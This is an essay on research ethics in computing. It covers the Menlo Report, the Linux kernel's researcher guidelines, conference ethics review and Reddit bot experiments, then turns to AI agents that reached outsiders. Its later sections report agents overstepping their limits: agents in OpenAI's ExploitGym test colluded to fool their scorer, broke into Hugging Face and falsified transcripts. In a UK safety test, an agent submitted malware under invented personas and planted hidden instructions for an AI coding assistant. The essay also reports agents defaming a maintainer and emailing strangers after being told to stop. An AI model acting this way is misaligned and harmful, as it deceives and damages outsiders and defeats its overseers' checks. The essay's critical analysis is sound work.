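A working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security published ethical principles for computing research eight years before the Minnesota researchers sent their patches. These principles already covered most of what went wrong in the Linux, Princeton and Zurich experiments, but hardly anyone had to follow them.

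### The Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) built on the 1979 Belmont Report, whose principles underlie the US rules on research with human subjects. Belmont held that researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, weigh harms against benefits, and distribute the burdens of research fairly. *The Menlo Report* added a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for the results.

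The group's most useful idea was that ethics boards should begin by asking whether a project could harm humans. Boards usually begin by asking whether it has human subjects, but computing researchers often study a machine or a program that people depend on. The Minnesota and Princeton studies could both plainly harm someone, so under the group's test it would not have mattered that Minnesota's board thought the maintainers were not subjects, or that Princeton's thought its study was about websites' policies.

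Other passages fit the later cases closely. In them, the group advised researchers to find out which contracts and private agreements apply to their work and design the study to respect them. It also said that one member's consent does not count as consent from the other members of a community. The group warned that ethics boards often knew too little about computing and might wrongly exempt risky projects, and that computing researchers often never went to a board because they believed they weren't studying people, a mistake Wu and Lu made in 2020.

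Some of the text is less protective. The group suggested that platform owners might consent on behalf of their customers when researchers can't practicably ask each one. By that reasoning, Facebook might have been able to consent to the emotional contagion study for the users it was experimenting on. The group also described how a researcher could justify never debriefing people who had received a fake phishing email, by arguing that learning of the deception might hurt them more than a real attack would.

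The biggest weakness was enforcement, since the group recommended no particular mechanism and hoped for self-regulation. EPIC (2012), a privacy organisation, had objected to this during the department's comment period, urging it to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting principles that nobody could enforce. EPIC was right about enforcement, though privacy law would have done little for a maintainer who received a bad patch.

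Conferences were slow to take up the Menlo Report. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) read 99 calls for papers from the four leading computer security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. No call mentioned the report until 2022, and interviewees found it hard to put into practice. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had mentioned ethics earlier, first in its 2017 call, about three years before it accepted the Minnesota paper.

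### The kernel's rules for researchers

In March 2022, the kernel project published the guidelines that the Linux Foundation's advisory board, the TAB, had promised. Cook (2022), in *[PATCH v3] Documentation/process*, presented them as a follow-up to the Minnesota incident.

The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study the public code, mailing lists and past commits without asking. Researchers who experiment on developers' behaviour must fully disclose the experiment to each developer involved and get that developer's explicit agreement. The guidelines treat maintainers as having consented to patches sent in good faith, but not to deliberately flawed ones. A later addition discourages even honest survey emails, because answering them takes developers' time and doesn't benefit them.

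This is stricter than asking community leaders to approve the test, which Wu and Lu said they should have done. As written, the guidelines rule out a secret test even if the whole TAB supports it, because the reviewers would not have agreed. That protects maintainers well, but it leaves outside researchers with no procedure for proposing a realistic test of whether reviewers catch malicious patches. Attackers won't follow the guidelines, so the project may be giving up a useful test.

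The guidelines deal better with the confusion of April 2021, when Kroah-Hartman took Pakki's careless patches for another experiment. Researchers who send a patch should now explain how they found the bug, what tools they used and how they tested the fix. In a sample message, the senders say that they found the bug with an experimental analysis tool and had no device to test the fix on. If Pakki's patches had come with a note like that, Kroah-Hartman would have had less reason to suspect a trick.

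The guidelines don't assign anyone to check that researchers comply, and they set no penalty. In practice, maintainers judge each patch as it arrives and can refuse patches from people they no longer trust, but they have no way to spot a researcher who uses a false name and doesn't disclose the study. The guidelines do make it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that they didn't know the community objected, and they give ethics boards something specific to consult.

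### Ethics review at security conferences

The IEEE Symposium and USENIX Security, another leading conference, introduced research ethics committees in 2022. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Minnesota paper when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics. One senior researcher thought the paper was only "a catalyst" for a change already under way.

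These committees see a paper when the authors submit it for publication. If a reviewer flags a concern, one or two committee members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation. The conference chairs then decide. They can reject the paper, or in some cases publish it with a statement about its ethics.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires every author to complete an ethics field for its 2027 meeting. Authors who experimented on other people's live systems should explain how they limited the harm. The symposium's examples of harm include wasting employees' time and upsetting or confusing a system's owners or users, so a reviewer applying them would have had good grounds to flag the Princeton emails.

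The stated penalty for an ethical failing is rejection. Authors who submit the same paper to two conferences face penalties lasting more than a year, and those who break the rules on using generative AI may get a ban of similar length. The chairs keep a general power to take other measures, but it is odd that the call specifies a ban for submitting a paper twice but not for harming people during the research.

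USENIX Security went further in 2025 by making an ethics section compulsory, a step it later partly reversed. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Many authors had overlooked the new requirement, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how many studies were unethical.

For 2026, USENIX asked for an appendix of up to one page. Authors had to consider everyone the research might affect, including people harmed by its publication, and explain why they had decided to go ahead. USENIX said approval from an ethics board was not enough, because such boards aren't expected to know computer security research well. It also said that researchers should generally debrief people even after mild deception, and that it is unethical to foresee a harm, proceed anyway, and then write about how others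 might avoid it.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, makes the appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still assess each paper's ethics, and the conference can reject a paper on those grounds. USENIX expects ordinary studies to need little analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on the risky ones. There is some sense in that, since several of Hantke's interviewees had warned that too many requirements would lead to empty compliance, such as authors getting a language model to write the ethics section.

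But an optional appendix depends on authors recognising that their study is risky. Wu and Lu might well have left it out. A reviewer could have asked them for more information, but would first have had to notice the problem without their help.

### Guidance, a promise and account bans

The Association of Internet Researchers, a scholarly society, has its own ethics guidance. Sen and colleagues took their point about the limits of debriefing from the 2020 edition. They say internet-research guidelines in general cover consent on platforms, people's expectations of privacy, and whether researchers use information in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. Such guidance can help researchers who want to plan a study well, but it relies on ethics committees and journals to make others follow it.

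The University of Zurich's ethics committee promised r/changemyview's moderators that it would coordinate with communities before any similar experiment, which could prevent harm. But the team behind the Reddit experiment had ignored the committee, and unless the university gives the committee the power to refuse a study, researchers could ignore a community's objections in the same way. The promise also doesn't specify what the committee would do if a community's moderators refused.

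Platforms can act without a university's help, although their rules vary. Sen and colleagues note that X allows some kinds of automation, while Facebook and the anonymous messaging app Yik Yak strictly forbid it. Reddit has long been fairly friendly to bots. In an informal code of conduct, its users ask developers to put "bot" in the account's name. Reddit enforces its rules partly by limiting what outside software can do on the site and partly by banning accounts. Neither method involves reading a research plan, and a ban usually comes after the account has reached people.

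### The Reddit awards experiment

Another university team began collecting data on Reddit in April 2025, the same month r/changemyview's moderators revealed the Zurich experiment. Hiroki Oda, Kinga Makovi, Taha Yasseri and Milena Tsvetkova continued until January 2026 and describe the study in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*.

The team wanted to know whether praise changes people's later behavior, and whether it matters if the praise comes from a person or a bot. Their software gave Reddit awards, which are badges that appear below a post or comment and cost the giver about a dollar. Each award came with a short private message. Some accounts presented themselves as human and greeted the recipient as a "Reddit stranger", while others announced that they were bots. The message attributed the award to the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity,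 or to a lottery win. The two identities and four reasons made eight conditions, and a ninth group received nothing. The team collected 2,442 observations, of which roughly 2,170 involved an award.

The same software ran both kinds of account, so the "human" ones were bots too. The praise was also false in a sense, because the researchers assigned the reasons for it at random. Someone could be complimented on their empathy for a comment about budgeting.

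The team had approval from the London School of Economics but did not ask for consent, arguing that the experiment depended on realistic interventions. They called the deception mild, which seems fair. They also took more care over the choice of people than the Zurich researchers had:

- They chose 12 general forums, such as r/books and r/personalfinance, and avoided those about politics, mental health and self-help.
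- They screened posts for sensitive subjects with a word list and then with GPT-4, and removed several problem cases that had got through.
- They dropped a plan to post AI-written public comments, because the comments were generic and repetitive and might have annoyed people.
- They decided against collecting more data once the awards seemed to bring no benefit.

Overall, the awards did not make people more active. People who received a lottery award from a bot posted somewhat less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. When a supposed human praised someone's moral integrity, that person's later posts attracted more votes. Neither result is strong evidence, because the team had planned to correct for the large number of comparisons but reported uncorrected figures. They acknowledge that the effect of moral praise disappears under a stricter test. The clearest finding was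 that people were more likely to reply to an apparent human than to a bot.

Those replies are also the most uncomfortable part of the study. Many recipients sent friendly private messages of thanks, some to a "longtime fan" of Reddit that was really a program, and the researchers downloaded the messages. These thanks don't show that the recipients would have agreed to take part, because they didn't know there was an experiment. The team concluded that platforms must clearly label artificial agents, although half of the study's own experimental conditions broke that rule.

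### How the awards study fares under the rules

An ethics board could reasonably have waived consent for this experiment. An unexpected badge and a kind sentence carry no more risk than everyday life, and people react differently when they know a researcher is about to praise them. The team had much less reason to leave out the moderators, since it could have asked them without alerting the recipients. The paper mentions no permission from moderators, although those of r/science, one of the 12 forums, had already helped researchers run experiments.

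Reddit's controls did not prevent the experiment either. The company had stopped allowing outside applications to give awards automatically, so the researchers used a program that operated a web browser, clicking buttons and filling in fields as a person would. The paper does not justify working around that restriction, though the Menlo Report says researchers should identify such limits in advance and respect them. About six months in, Reddit shadow-banned two of the "human" accounts, but the others continued.

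The single debriefing post was to appear on r/all when the study was published, with a list of the accounts and a link to the paper. Someone who received an award in April 2025 would therefore wait at least nine months for an explanation, and would probably never see it. r/all collects popular posts from across Reddit and doesn't take direct submissions, so the post would have to go elsewhere on the site and get enough votes to appear there. The team had already sent each recipient an individual message, and another could have reminded them of the award.

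The awards study was far less harmful than the Zurich one, but it is still a useful test because the researchers were trying to be careful. They cited an article on the Zurich controversy, admitted that they were "deeply aware" of the missing consent, and had formal approval. Even so, the public objections from r/changemyview's moderators seem to have changed little about how this team dealt with communities.

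### When each rule takes effect

Most of the new rules cover other communities or publications, so they could not have helped the people who received awards. The rules also differ in how early anyone checks.

| Rule | Who checks | When | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Report | The researchers themselves, unless a board or conference adopts it | From planning onwards | Nothing specified |
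| Kernel guidelines | Maintainers, informally | When a patch or message arrives | Nothing specified, but maintainers can refuse patches |
| IEEE Symposium | Reviewers, the ethics committee and the chairs | After submission | Possible rejection |
| USENIX Security | Reviewers and the chairs | After submission | Possible rejection |
| Internet researchers' guidance | The researchers, or a board that uses it | From planning onwards | Depends on the board or journal |
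| Zurich's promise | The university's ethics committee | Before the experiment | Unclear, since the committee could only advise |
| Reddit's rules | Reddit's filters and staff | Once accounts are active | Bans and sometimes legal demands |

Of these, only Zurich's promise would have someone outside the research team consult the community before the experiment starts. An ordinary ethics committee also reviews a study before it starts, as the London School of Economics' committee did, but it may approve the study without asking whether the moderators know about it. Adding that question to the standard application form would take little effort, and it would have revealed that the moderators did not know about either Reddit study.

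Conference rules can still deter researchers before a study begins. A doctoral student who expects reviewers to ask about wasted time and deception has a reason to design a gentler study, and USENIX advises authors to start thinking about ethics as early as possible. The deterrent is weaker if the rules change every year or the researchers plan to publish elsewhere. But rejection comes too late for the people in the experiment. By the time anyone could have reviewed the Minnesota paper, the maintainers had already spent their time on the patches.

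Some security researchers want review to begin earlier. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals for researchers to register their plans before collecting data, and for a network of review boards to assess security studies at an early stage. A board that included a kernel developer would probably have recognised in the summer of 2020 that the Minnesota study involved people. Registration would be of little use here without an ethical review, since the awards team registered its hypotheses in advance and this did not protect the recipients.

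Even an excellent early review would reach only people who consider themselves researchers or need a university's approval. That leaves out Yannic Kilcher and anyone who deploys an AI agent to get code merged.

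## AI agents that reached people who had not agreed to deal with them

Some operators of AI agents describe their work as an experiment. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village to find out what agents do with open-ended goals, and the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh later called it a social experiment. Both let their agents write to or about strangers without reading the messages first. In July 2026, agents in two safety tests also reached outsiders, although the testers had not meant them to contact anyone.

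### Thank-you emails from AI Village

Sage gives each agent in AI Village a computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs", meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they would do it.

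Sage had some warning that the agents might bother people. For one goal, the agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 participants, and Sage had to stop them from misleading people about payment and ethics approval. Later, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained false claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Sage published a blog post about these emails in November.

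On December 22, Sage's Adam Binksmith gave ten agents a new goal, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces in full. He asked them to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act counted only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. He suggested that they split up and try different things, and did not mention email.

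The agents mostly sent thank-you notes. On the first day Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. They kept spreadsheets and checked that each message had left the outbox. A note to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills, had "no reply needed" in the subject line. By Christmas Day the running total had reached 157 acts. According to AI Digest's summary of the week, which was written by an AI model and may be inaccurate, the agents sent hundreds of emails and received one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business. Binksmith's condition was that people appreciate the act, but the agents had in effect replaced it with sending the message, which they could do by themselves.

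In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's public logs to reconstruct how one of these notes reached Pike. Opus found his email address in the record of a code change, where GitHub displays it even if the author's profile hides it. About six minutes later, it sent him six paragraphs thanking him for his work on the Go programming language and other projects. Pike's furious public reply was mostly about what he saw AI companies doing to the planet and society, and the insult of being thanked by their machines for striving for simpler software, and he did not complain about lost time.

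Opus signed the email with its model name and a link to AI Village, above a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system whose conversations are published online by default. But the email did not name Sage, and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which develops Claude but had no role in running the project. The notice also meant that anyone who wrote back to complain could expect the complaint to be published.

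Two other programmers complained directly. Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked Opus to confirm that it had raised the matter with the other agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." Both complaints are listed in the summary at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but Opus emailed van Rossum at about 18:28, according to the logs, so the time is wrong for at least one of them. If it is right for Abramov's, Opus wrote to Pike half an hour after being told to stop.

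Binksmith then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and soon afterwards not to post code changes or comments on GitHub either. The agents complied at once, wrote one another a guide to kindness based on consent, and built a web form where people could ask for help. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions when the agents began writing to charities. Willison first thought that Sage should have taken away their email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could register a new one. Neither Binksmith's reply nor AI Digest's record mentions a follow-up to the recipients, though another unrequested email might have annoyed them again.

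### The person behind MJ Rathbun

Anyone who got an email from AI Village could look up the project, but Shambaugh could not find out who was running MJ Rathbun, the agent behind the crabby-rathbun account. Its operator wrote to him in mid-February 2026 but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was supposed to find bugs in such projects, fix them and propose the changes. It was also supposed to blog often about its work so the operator could follow along without getting messages. It set its own reminders to check for replies. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

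The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, where it could not leak the operator's personal data, and had it switch between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. These precautions protected the operator. The only protection for the maintainers who would have to deal with the agent was a line in its personality file telling it not to be an asshole.

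The rest of that file encouraged the opposite. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully it. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to defeat its safeguards, and he found no sign of any.

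Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposal because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then searched the internet for personal information about him and used it in a post of about 1,100 words. In a second post that day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent said it would watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

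The agent, Rathbun, was inconsistent about what it was. In *About MJ Rathbun*, on its website, it introduced itself as "a scientific programmer", but in its posts about the dispute it argued openly for the rights of AI contributors.

It is still uncertain whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own initiative. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but also wrote "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". Shambaugh used the account's activity records to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He also thought the posts came too quickly for a human to have researched and written them. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the operator could have sent instructions at any point in those hours. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the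 operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. These are the target's own estimates, though he also set out the evidence against his preferred explanation.

The operator's conduct afterwards is less open to dispute. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive.

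Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He knew the author was an AI, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger coming after him. He had also frozen his credit reports and removed his details from data brokers long before. He doubted that "the next thousand people" would be as well prepared. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out that readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations.

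### Agents looking for $20

Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, described more than a dozen emails that the news site Futurism had received in six weeks from agents on a network called iLands. Some offered to sell articles or fact-checking, and others offered the chance to "name any street on Earth". One agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. It said that every action used up part of its budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic".

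Kaixin Tang, the founder of PawLogic, the company behind the network, said in the press release *iLands launches* that most agents finish a task and reset, and that the company wanted to know what changes when work, money and mistakes carry forward. An agent that has to cover its own costs has a reason to look for customers, and journalists' addresses are easy to find.

All these emails stated in the subject line that they came from an AI agent. Yet Yun's profile picture looked like a child of about ten or twelve, and its message appealed to people's sympathy for a child who needed money. Even a reader who knows that Yun is software can feel uncomfortable about refusing. The emails were also vague about who was responsible. iLands calls itself a "user-generated agent network", so a recipient may not know whether the company or one of its users decided what Yun should do.

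Yun also wrote that it had not pitched to one outlet because of the outlet's published policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, the policy saved an editor some time, but an agent's report of its own restraint is weak evidence.

An agent with an even tighter budget emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier reports that the agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had set rules about borrowing the operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human, but no rule against contacting strangers.

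### Is an unwanted email a real harm?

Binksmith expected the AI Village emails had wasted very little of people's time. In an argument about the Pike email on the forum Hacker News, benatkin went further and suggested that it was "manufactured ragebait" to say a thank-you note affected someone without consent. Another commenter, davorak, replied that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so the message was just spam.

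Binksmith has a good case if we consider only the time the agents took from people. If all 157 acts in the agents' tally were emails and each took a minute to read, they took less than three hours in total, spread over many people. Anyone with a public email address gets worse messages every week, so opening an unwanted thank-you note is clearly minimal risk by the Common Rule's standard.

Jay, a software developer who sells a database tool, took a middle position in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*. After Jay mentioned the tool in a Hacker News thread with more than a thousand comments, an iLands agent emailed to offer research on the tool's competitors for $20, and another company's agent emailed to question its pricing. Jay did not find either email "scandalous", because both were relevant, short and open about coming from an AI, and a human consultant could have written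 them.

Jay objected to how little effort an agent's emails take to send. A human consultant would have needed a few minutes to find the comment and look at the website, which limits how many such emails one person can send. An agent can do the same for everyone in the thread, and each recipient still has to read the email. Jay also worried that people would post fewer details about their work if every detail might attract a sales pitch.

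The burden is also likely to fall unevenly, because agents looking for someone to thank or sell to will often choose the same well-known people. On Christmas Day, Opus was considering Linus Torvalds and Brendan Eich for its next email, although according to AI Digest's summary, Haiku, an agent in the same project, had written to both of them the day before. Binksmith's estimate is reasonable for one week of one project, but it is little help in predicting how much email Torvalds would get if thousands of operators did the same.

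An operator who does not read an agent's outgoing emails cannot know whether their contents are trivial. The charities that Sage's agents contacted in the autumn mostly received false claims, and MJ Rathbun's operator had expected blog posts about bug fixes. Jay proposed that agents should contact only people their owner would have contacted personally. That rule would have prevented most of the kindness emails, and it would make the owner think about each recipient at least once.

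### The break-in at Hugging Face

The operators in the other two incidents were trying to measure dangerous abilities before the public encountered them. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual refusals so the test would show their full ability, and had limited their network access to installing software packages.

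Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. They took no payment from the company and gave their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, but they said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

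Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some agents looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. From July 8, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the discussion was about how to fool the program that scored their answers. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face to look for clues about how that program worked. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought curiosity about the scoring was the stronger motive.

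Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The first sign of the intrusion at Hugging Face was an alert from the company's own monitoring. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that the intruder had moved through several internal systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. The company told law enforcement about the intrusion and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

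The staff could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on. When the staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. OpenAI had turned down its safeguards for the test, so for a while the intruding agents worked under fewer restrictions than the staff investigating them. The staff then switched to a freely available model on their own machines.

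OpenAI took several days to realise that it was the source of the break-in. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about activity on its own network led it to investigate the ExploitGym agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. It made the connection public on July 21. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

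Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He is probably right, but the lack of malice did not shorten the clean-up. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Some of the people affected were much less visible than Hugging Face. The agents had found login details that users of various services had left exposed online. OpenAI identified four accounts, each on a different service, that the agents had used during the attack. The agents passed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services, so the account holders would find out only if those services told them.

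Investigators normally rely on an agent's transcript, the log of its actions, to find out what it did to other people. Here the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and they had falsified parts of about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues checked. The falsifications were small, and where the agents explained their purpose, it was always to deceive the scoring program rather than a person. But an operator who wants to tell bystanders exactly what happened would have to check the transcripts against other evidence.

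### Invented supporters in a British safety test

On July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a British government test began taking unsanctioned actions against outsiders. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had to break into a network and complete a challenge such as finding protected data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had broken through restrictions to reach the internet, but AISI had deliberately given its agents access so that they could download tools.

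AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but that rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task, and later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts. AISI attributed most of the actions to a single agent's sustained effort.

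That agent mistakenly treated a real programmer's software as a way into the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to the programmer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had seen in its test environment. The agent opened a GitHub account as "miraholt31" and proposed a change containing malicious code to the programmer's project, myNetwork. The programmer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers in 2020, except that nobody was ready to stop the change if it was approved.

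Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless, claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. The agent was already posting as a person it had invented, and it then invented a second, "lbrandt-dev", who joined the discussion as a user of the software and claimed to have reviewed the change and found it helpful.

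Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI, and that he began to doubt himself after reading both accounts' replies. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the proposal. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and had placed hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a GitHub post.

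AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, which seems to mean that no attack did damage. That may well be correct, but it leaves out the time that Demir and the maintainer spent on the fake proposal, and Demir's experience of having two apparent strangers tell him he was wrong when he was right. AISI did acknowledge that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

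AISI wanted the agent to solve the simulated network and never told it to deceive anyone. AISI also didn't tell the agent to avoid deceiving people, because it didn't think models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, AISI mistakenly supplied the wrong prompt, which led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. That probably made their behaviour worse, but some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions. It is unclear from the agent's reasoning whether it knew that the people were real, since at some points it seemed to recognise the real world and at others it seemed to think everything was part of the test.

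It is also unclear how much the agents were allowed to do online. OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. But AISI said one cause was the lack of specific instructions against exploiting internet access. The prompts for the two networks may have differed on this point.

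Demir had challenged the agent before AISI stopped it. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team got an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute ended all the runs within an hour. It had not acted on an earlier warning. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that this model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering (tricking people into giving access). AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so such a refusal could not trigger an alarm.

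Before publishing its account on August 4, AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with and to remove what the agent had left behind. It also contacted the other affected parties. Someone who had argued with miraholt31 got an explanation within about ten days, compared with months for the people the Zurich accounts had deceived.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding live monitoring and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. There is some reason to expect more cases, because Anthropic had already disclosed that its models compromised three real organisations during testing after someone accidentally left internet access open.

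AISI stressed that the events were few and happened under unusual conditions, in configurations that ordinary customers cannot buy. It also announced an independent review by METR, whose scope the two organisations were still discussing. The review does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Apart from the public exchange on GitHub and what Demir told Reuters, most of what outsiders know about the incident still comes from the institute that ran the test.

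## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not

Social psychologists have long used confederates, people who secretly work for the researcher, in experiments. Stanley Milgram had confederates stand on a pavement and stare up at a building, and passers-by looked up too. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, proposed giving bots this role online and drew up guidelines for doing it ethically.

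They expected that researchers would often be unable to get informed consent, so they focused on keeping risk minimal. Bots should run only on sites that already have bots, and they should act like ordinary users, which rules out unusually high activity and private messages to random strangers. Researchers should add protections such as word filters, and should find out beforehand who is likely to meet the bot and whether those people would mind. AI Village's thank-you emails would have broken the rule about acting like ordinary users on the first day.

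Krafft and colleagues had in mind fairly predictable bots run by researchers who answer to a university. The operator of an AI agent may have no hypothesis to test and belong to no university, in which case no ethics committee reviews the plan. They may also be anonymous, and can reach thousands of people for almost nothing. Most importantly, the operator may not know whom the agent will contact or what it will tell them. These differences affect some of the older safeguards much more than others.

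| Safeguard | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | In part | Operators often can't name the people in advance, and asking is itself an unrequested message |
| Community permission | Fully, where there is a community | One published answer can cover many people and every operator |
| Disclosure | Fully | Most operators have no experiment that honesty would spoil |
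| Prior review | In part | Reviewers can check an agent's tools and limits, but not its future messages |
| Limits on burden | Fully | Agents remove the effort that used to restrain senders |
| Debriefing and repair | Fully after deception or harm | Honest, labelled contact leaves nothing to reveal |

### Individual consent

Asking each person first would have spoiled part of the Minnesota and Zurich studies. An operator who only wants code merged has no such reason to avoid asking. But Krafft and colleagues pointed out that messaging people to ask whether they will take part may be more intrusive than the experiment. An agent that emailed 10,000 people to ask whether it could email them would have the same problem, because the requests themselves would be 10,000 unsolicited emails.

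Some online communities invite certain kinds of contact. The Linux kernel's guidelines treat maintainers as having consented to patches sent in good faith, and many smaller projects ask strangers for help. If a project has no rule against agents, an honest patch from an agent labelled as one seems to fall within that invitation.

The invitation does not cover deception, profiling, or a test of how the maintainer reacts. An operator who wants any of these needs consent or an ethics committee's waiver, just as a researcher would, even if software writes the messages.

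Consent is no help at all when the operator doesn't expect the agent to contact anyone.

### The Linux study and the UK test

In August 2020, strangers using false names sent harmful code to Linux maintainers. In July 2026, the maintainer of myNetwork also received harmful code sent under false names, when an agent attacked the project during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

| | Linux study | UK test |
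|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the harmful code | Researchers | An AI agent |
| Whether anyone planned the deception in advance | Yes | No |
| What the code would have added | A bug | Malware |
| Who was ready to stop it after approval | The researchers | Nobody |
| What happened after an objection | The sender ignored it or apologised | The agent disguised the code and invented a supporter |
| Time until the details became public | About eight months | About ten days |

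The maintainers were in much the same position. Each saw an unfamiliar name, a plausible explanation and a few lines of code, and had to decide whether to trust them. None could tell what the sender intended or whether a university or a government institute was behind the account. Their main protection was ordinary code review, and in the UK test they also needed a student's help.

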